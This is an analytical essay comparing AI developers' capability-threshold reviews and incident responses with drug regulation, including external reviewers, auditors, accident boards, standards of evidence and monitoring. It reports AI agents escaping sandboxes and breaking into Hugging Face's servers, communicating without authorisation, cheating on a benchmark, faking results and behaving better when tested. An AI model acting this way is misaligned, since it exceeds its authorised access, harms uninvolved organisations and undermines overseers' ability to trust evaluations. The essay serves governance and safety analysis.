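Under Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an external reviewer reads a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and publishes an opinion on its reasoning, its conclusions and the company's redactions. Anthropic asks for the opinion within 30 days. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic says it wants their judgements to "carry significant weight" with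 the public and its own staff.

The policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much.

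Williams and Freund, who studied version 3.0 of the policy for the research organisation GovAI, objected that these conditions were narrow and that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". The first condition is also flawed because the duty to hold a review begins only after Anthropic has decided that its model has crossed the threshold, whereas a reviewer would be most useful when this is unclear. If the company wrongly rates a model below the threshold, it has no duty to hold the review that might catch the mistake.

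Anthropic partly fixed this in April 2026, when version 3.2 let the trust request a review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trust does not have to wait for the company's executives to find a crossing, so it could request a review after an incident. Anthropic has also gone beyond its rules. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) records that Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 before it had declared any model over the threshold. METR later reviewed the August Risk Report too. But Anthropic can stop these voluntary reviews, and even a required review leaves the final decision with its executives.

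### Finer thresholds fixed in advance

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research argues that companies' capability thresholds are worded too loosely to trigger safeguards reliably and too differently for outsiders to compare. Pistillo proposes replacing these broad thresholds with "precursory capabilities", smaller abilities that a model would need before it could do something very dangerous. Standards bodies would draw up a common list, and companies would adopt it in place of their own definitions. The UK government had made a similar recommendation, that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold.

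For OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity tier, such a list might include finding an unknown flaw, writing a working exploit for it, escaping a sandbox and moving between machines, each without human help. The agents in July did all four. With such a list, outsiders could have argued about a few specific facts instead of the meaning of "many" and "hardened". A standards body would also be slower to change a definition than a company that finds its own threshold inconvenient.

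The main argument against this comes from Anthropic's policy, where the company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. For example, models mastered the software tasks that Anthropic had used as an early check for automated research. If a standards body takes years to agree on a list, models could outgrow it before it is published.

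This is a good reason not to let one fixed test decide a rating, but a weaker reason to have no fixed tests. A company could treat a listed result as a trigger for reassessment and still use judgement to decide the rating. Outsiders would still not make the decision, but an unreasonable rating would be easier to spot.

### Independent auditors

An auditor could have more power than a reviewer if a company needed the auditor's approval before relying on a rating. Anthropic would ideally have third parties judge developers' safety arguments, and it suggests that auditors or standards bodies might do so voluntarily in the meantime. Its reason is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like.

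Williams and Freund report another argument for taking the decision away from companies. Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite, which reduced what crossing a threshold would require, partly by saying that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Giving the decision to an auditor, who wouldn't have to pay for those measures, would address the same incentive while leaving the requirements in place.

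Existing commitments fall well short of that. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes". California's legislature removed a requirement for even this limited kind of audit from SB 53.

The most serious difficulty is that hardly anyone is ready to do the work. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing reports like its own. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help to create them by promising to use them. New audit firms would depend on a few very large clients, each of which could switch auditors after an unfavorable opinion. A public body could reduce the pressure to please clients by choosing the auditor and charging the developer a fee, much as drug companies pay for the FDA's reviews without choosing their reviewers.

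An annual audit would have missed everything that happened at OpenAI from the first escapes in May to Astra's release in September. To deal with incidents, an auditor would need the right to withdraw its approval between audits.

### An accident investigation board

An accident investigation board would give investigators a legal right to the wider access that METR called for after the Hugging Face intrusion. The idea comes from aviation, where international rules call for inquiries into near misses as well as crashes, to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. People may speak more freely to investigators who are not trying to punish anyone, which could help at OpenAI while California is suing it.

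Such a board would establish what happened but would not usually decide what to do about it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to follow them. The government must reply to each recommendation within 90 days. A similar rule for AI could require a company to publish a new determination, with reasons, within a fixed time after the board questioned a rating. The company would still make the determination, but it could no longer stay silent, as OpenAI has about its research model.

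The main objection is that investigations are slow. The safety board often takes a year or more to finish one, while OpenAI released a more capable model about seven weeks after the intrusion ended. A late finding about an aircraft is still useful because aircraft stay in service for decades, but an AI model might no longer be in use by the time an investigation ends. A preliminary report within a month, which is common in aviation, would help. The board would also need the power to preserve the model. OpenAI had good reason to shut down its research model in July, but it could have kept a secure copy for investigators to test.

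## The cases compared: evidence, conflicts of interest and time

The table covers five AI decisions and three drugs. Its last three columns give the time from the first sign of a problem to recognition, from recognition to a determination, and from the determination to action.

| Case | Who held the four powers | Main evidence | First interval | Second interval | Third interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
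| OpenAI's research model | OpenAI held all four | Records of the Hugging Face intrusion | 15 to 55 days | **No determination published** | None to measure; OpenAI shut the model down within 5 days of recognition |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI held all four | Working exploits in tests | A few days | 26 days | Restrictions came before the rating |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic held all four | Weapon-planning trial | Not known | **No determination published**; precautionary rating instead | Safeguards in place at release |
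| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Anthropic held all four; METR could comment | Staff survey, then estimates of acceleration | Not known | Rated below the threshold in February and August 2026; still disputed in November | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | AISI had the records and could stop its own test; Anthropic held the rest | Records of the test runs | Up to 3 days | **No determination published**; Anthropic raised its risk estimate within 17 days | Anthropic described new safeguards 34 days after the discovery |
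| Elevidys | The FDA could reopen, decide and impose; Sarepta held much of the evidence | Two deaths from liver failure | 98 days | 143 days | Same day |
| Rofecoxib | The FDA could reopen and decide; Merck ran the trials and had to agree to a new label | A placebo-controlled trial | About 3 months | 25 months to a new label, 4½ years to a clear answer | 6 days |
| Rosiglitazone | Regulators could reopen, decide and impose; GSK held most of the evidence | Pooled results of 42 trials | About 2 years | 1½ years to a boxed warning, over 4 years to restrictions | 14 months for the US restrictions |

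All three drug cases ended in a public decision about the product, although Merck made the final decision on rofecoxib. Neither of the two AI cases that began with an incident led to a published ruling on a capability threshold. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold to apply to Mythos 5, but OpenAI had one for its research model.

The intervals are approximate because people can disagree about which event was the first sign. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent using a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May while looking for a missing file. Counting from that day would lengthen the first interval to 68 days, but a single stray login during training is unlikely to have made anyone doubt a capability rating. Rofecoxib's first interval could also start earlier, before the drug went on sale, when an FDA reviewer recorded a theoretical concern about clots.

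### Standards of proof

The FDA can require a warning when it has reasonable evidence that a drug causes a serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI needed less evidence to take precautions with Claude Opus 4 and Astra. It was enough that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI used a stricter standard for Astra's actual rating and cited working exploits as evidence.

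It is unclear what standard of evidence either company applies after an incident. OpenAI's promise to reassess models covered by European law sets a standard for starting a reassessment, but doesn't specify how much evidence would change the rating. Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify this either.

If OpenAI had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to the research model in July, it would have needed a positive reason to think the model was below Critical, which may have been hard to find. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI announced its part in the intrusion, argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

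A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. Suppose that incidents have cast doubt on the ratings of 100 models, and that 20 of them have crossed a threshold, but the reviewers don't know which 20. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Standard for raising a rating | Crossings found | Crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule out a crossing | 19 | 1 | 40 |
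| Reasonable evidence of a crossing | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| Near-certain proof | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Loosening the standard from "reasonable evidence" to "cannot rule out" finds four more dangerous models but causes 28 more false alarms, or seven for each extra model found. The looser standard is therefore better if missing a dangerous model is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring near-certain proof is hard to justify in this example, because it avoids 11 false alarms compared with "reasonable evidence" but misses seven more dangerous models. It makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

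The answer also depends on how many of the models have crossed the threshold. Suppose the same reviewers, with the same error rates, assess 100 models before release and without an incident, and only two have crossed. The "cannot rule out" standard would cause about 86 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous model identified. If an incident suggests that a model is more capable than its tests indicated, the model is more likely to have crossed, so this looser standard is easier to justify after such an incident than before release. Yet OpenAI publicly applied it to Astra before release and not to the research model after the intrusion.

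The harm from each of the two errors also varies between cases. The boxed warning on varenicline was a false alarm that probably left some smokers without treatment. A false alarm about an internal research model wastes the developer's time and computing power, but no patient or customer loses a product they rely on. A false alarm about a model already in wide use would do more harm, because businesses and security teams might suddenly lose a tool.

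Drug regulators can limit the damage from a false alarm by choosing a mild measure, such as an addition to the label, before they consider a withdrawal. A Critical rating is much less flexible because OpenAI's framework requires a halt in development. In August, however, OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra. A company that could take such a step after any serious incident would have less reason to wait for strong evidence before acting.

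Frequent reviews can also produce false alarms. If a company reassessed a model after each of 80 incidents, and each reassessment had a 5% chance of wrongly raising the rating, it could expect about four false alarms. Grouping incidents with the same cause would reduce that number. So would starting with a short review, like the FDA's triage, that ends in either a fuller assessment or a written reason for not doing one.

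### Conflicts of interest

Drug manufacturers and AI developers run most of the tests on their own products and can lose money if the results lead to a warning or a higher rating. GSK disputed the case against rosiglitazone but still had to accept the regulators' decisions, whereas no regulator could overrule OpenAI's view of the research model's tier, whatever that view was.

In these cases, a reviewer's independence seems to have depended more on who set the scope than on who paid. GSK had to pay for the Duke institute's review of the RECORD trial, but the FDA decided what it would cover. METR took no fee from OpenAI for its inquiry into the intrusion. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who carried it out, could not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. Those were the subjects on which the company itself, rather than its models, was most open to criticism.

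There was a practical reason to keep the scope narrow, since three investigators had six days and more text than they could read. But OpenAI could have invited more people or given them more time. OpenAI wrote in August that it had also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its account of the intrusion. CrowdStrike had expertise that METR lacked, but OpenAI had invited both.

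Evaluators who depend on invitations have an interest in being invited back, which a list of payments would not show. METR acknowledged this problem after its inquiry. The FDA does not have it, because companies must send the agency their trial data whether or not they like its conclusions. Wang and colleagues studied the financial ties of commentators on rosiglitazone. A similar study of AI evaluators would have to count access to models as well as money.

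Public bodies can also have conflicts of interest. AISI, which is part of the British government, had to investigate a failure in its own test of Mythos 5, so it had a reason to blame the model instead of its own faulty prompts and open internet connection. It accepted part of the blame, but an outside investigator would have been better placed to divide responsibility between AISI and Anthropic.

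Staff who disagree take risks in both fields. David Graham was still publishing research on drug risks six years after his dispute with FDA managers over rofecoxib, whereas OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in October, for reasons the two sides dispute. The two cases are not a fair sample of either field. Still, Congress oversees the FDA and could call Graham as a witness, an advantage that did not depend on his managers' goodwill.

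Some OpenAI staff speak publicly. The California Attorney General quotes current and former employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control very soon. A general warning like this reveals no confidential information, but an employee who thinks a particular model has the wrong rating would usually have to cite test results or logs, and the company can more easily treat that as a breach of its rules.

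### Speed relative to a product's life

OpenAI took 26 days to rate Astra after first doubting its tier. It had not released the model, so its assessment is closer to a drug's approval than to a review of a drug already on sale. Rofecoxib's approval review took six months, and the FDA and Merck later took 25 months to put the VIGOR results on its label.

AI models also have much shorter product lives than drugs. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's system card 56 days before it released Astra, so the 26 days were almost half of that interval. Rofecoxib was on sale for about 64 months, and the 25 months before its new label were about two fifths of that. Measured this way, the two decisions took a similar share of a product's life.

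The research model compares badly on both measures. On 5 December, 138 days after OpenAI linked the model to the intrusion, the company still appeared not to have published a rating for it. By then OpenAI had rated three other models Critical in cybersecurity. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also in the High tier for AI self-improvement, according to an EconoTimes headline.

The harm from a delay depends on how many people are exposed during it, as well as on product life. Patients kept taking rofecoxib throughout the negotiations over its label. OpenAI had shut down its research model by 25 July, so the missing rating has probably put few people at direct risk. A rating would have been more useful for guiding later decisions.

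Delays are also easier to justify in drug safety, because some harms take months or years to appear in enough patients. Evidence about AI can emerge much faster. According to METR, agents in the July tests developed a way of cheating on all of ExploitGym's problems within four hours. OpenAI was slow mainly because people failed to recognise what the evidence meant.

The FDA's deadlines would therefore be far too long for AI. If OpenAI had used the agency's 45-day target, triage of the 27 June alert could have lasted until 11 August, four weeks after the agents had finished with Hugging Face. The rule would still have had some value in requiring somebody to open a file and record a decision.

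Because models are replaced so quickly, a finding about one is most useful if it also prompts a check of related models. The FDA did something similar with Elevidys when it took account of a death in a trial of a related therapy. Whether the research model's abilities should have affected expectations of Astra depends on how much the two models had in common, not on whether Astra took part in the intrusion.

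### Proposals to apply drug regulation to AI

Researchers compared AI models with drugs well before the incidents of 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew lessons from the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that regulators examine developers' safety evidence directly, keep checking models after release, and fund the work through compulsory fees on industry.

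Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubted that FDA-style approval would suit the most advanced models if governments copied it too simply. They pointed out that regulators would struggle to define the product, that the possible harms are deeply uncertain and may spread, and that many organisations help to build and use a model. They mainly criticised approval before release, but the same objections apply to monitoring afterwards.

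An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. Rofecoxib tablets contained the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, whereas a model's abilities can change with an update, new tools, different safeguards or a larger computing budget. OpenAI reported that, in the July tests, agents that did more reasoning were more likely to find and use the message board. This resembles the effect of a larger dose. Drug regulators approve a drug at particular doses for particular patients, and the FDA could warn about 50 mg of rofecoxib without treating 12.5 mg as equally dangerous. Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold could similarly state the tools and computing budget to which the decision applies. Anyone who later gave the model more of either would then know that the decision might not hold.

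METR has proposed a system closer to drug monitoring, in which companies would track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

A list of this kind has the same weakness as a drug database that depends on voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many events are missing. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a voluntary system in September and came with six reports from the previous six months. California says the company later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The two figures may be based on different definitions and cover different periods. Even so, an outsider who relied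 on the published reports could badly underestimate how often such events happen. Drug manufacturers, by contrast, cannot choose which serious and unexpected events to report.

### Exposure counts and background rates

Before drug regulators can interpret a cluster of reports, they usually have to estimate how many people took the drug (the exposure count) and how often the same harm happens to similar people who did not take it (the background rate). Heart attacks are common, so a few among rofecoxib's users would not have proved that the drug caused them.

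Most public lists of AI incidents don't give the total number of runs, so the figure of more than 80 losses of control is hard to interpret. It could come from a few thousand test runs or many millions. But the people who run a test can usually count every attempt. In the UK test, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), while the six other models did so in 1 of 79. A database of side effects has no equivalent of the other 34 Mythos 5 runs, because it doesn't record the people who had no side effects.

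The true rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 35%. This range assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not fully so, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The rate measures propensity, so it could not settle a capability rating.

After the intrusion, OpenAI was able to count past misbehaviour by running automated monitors over the logs of a training run that had contributed to the research model. A drug company cannot go back and measure something that nobody recorded about its patients. OpenAI found that as the run went on, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more frequent. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight to recognise this behaviour, so they may be worse at spotting misbehaviour of a kind that has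 not yet caused an incident.

Background rates matter a great deal for thresholds about helping people make weapons, because a novice might have found the same information without the model, so Anthropic's trial included a group that had only the internet. They hardly matter for thresholds about what a model can do alone. The agents' break-in to Hugging Face's servers, for example, would not have happened if the agents had not been running.

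### What one event can prove

For thresholds of the second kind, one well-documented event can be enough. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the intrusion the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. Establishing that it happened doesn't require a trial with thousands of patients, whereas a single case is seldom as convincing in drug safety.

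As a result, the argument over OpenAI's research model is largely about whether its targets were "hardened" and its strategy "novel". More logs would help only a little, because someone would still have to decide what those words mean and apply them to the case. A better trial, by contrast, could settle the dispute between Merck and its critics over rofecoxib.

Replaying an incident can answer some of the remaining factual questions. AISI could replay its test of Mythos 5 many times, changing one detail at a time, whereas doctors can't ethically repeat a heart attack to find out whether a drug caused it. OpenAI also concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, though that is little evidence about the research model's tier.

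Replays have limits that drug trials do not. A model may behave better when it detects a test, and it must also remain available to investigators. OpenAI did not keep the research model available when it quarantined the weights.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it faster than any drugmaker can withdraw a drug. Merck had to clear rofecoxib from pharmacies and tell patients to stop taking it, whereas OpenAI can stop serving a model to everyone at once. So monitoring after release can work well for such a model, as long as somebody acts on the results.

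It works much less well once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it, whatever the developer or a regulator later decides. Elevidys is a partial parallel because an infusion cannot be undone. But the FDA could still protect patients who had not yet received one, whereas no similar step would stop people from copying a published model.

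OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If so, thousands of people could download a model with a Critical ability before anyone reassessed it. Developers could still respond to the reassessment by holding back the next version and warning the owners of vulnerable systems, but they could not undo the release. The case for using the "cannot rule out" standard before release is therefore much stronger for a model with public weights than for one its developer can switch off.
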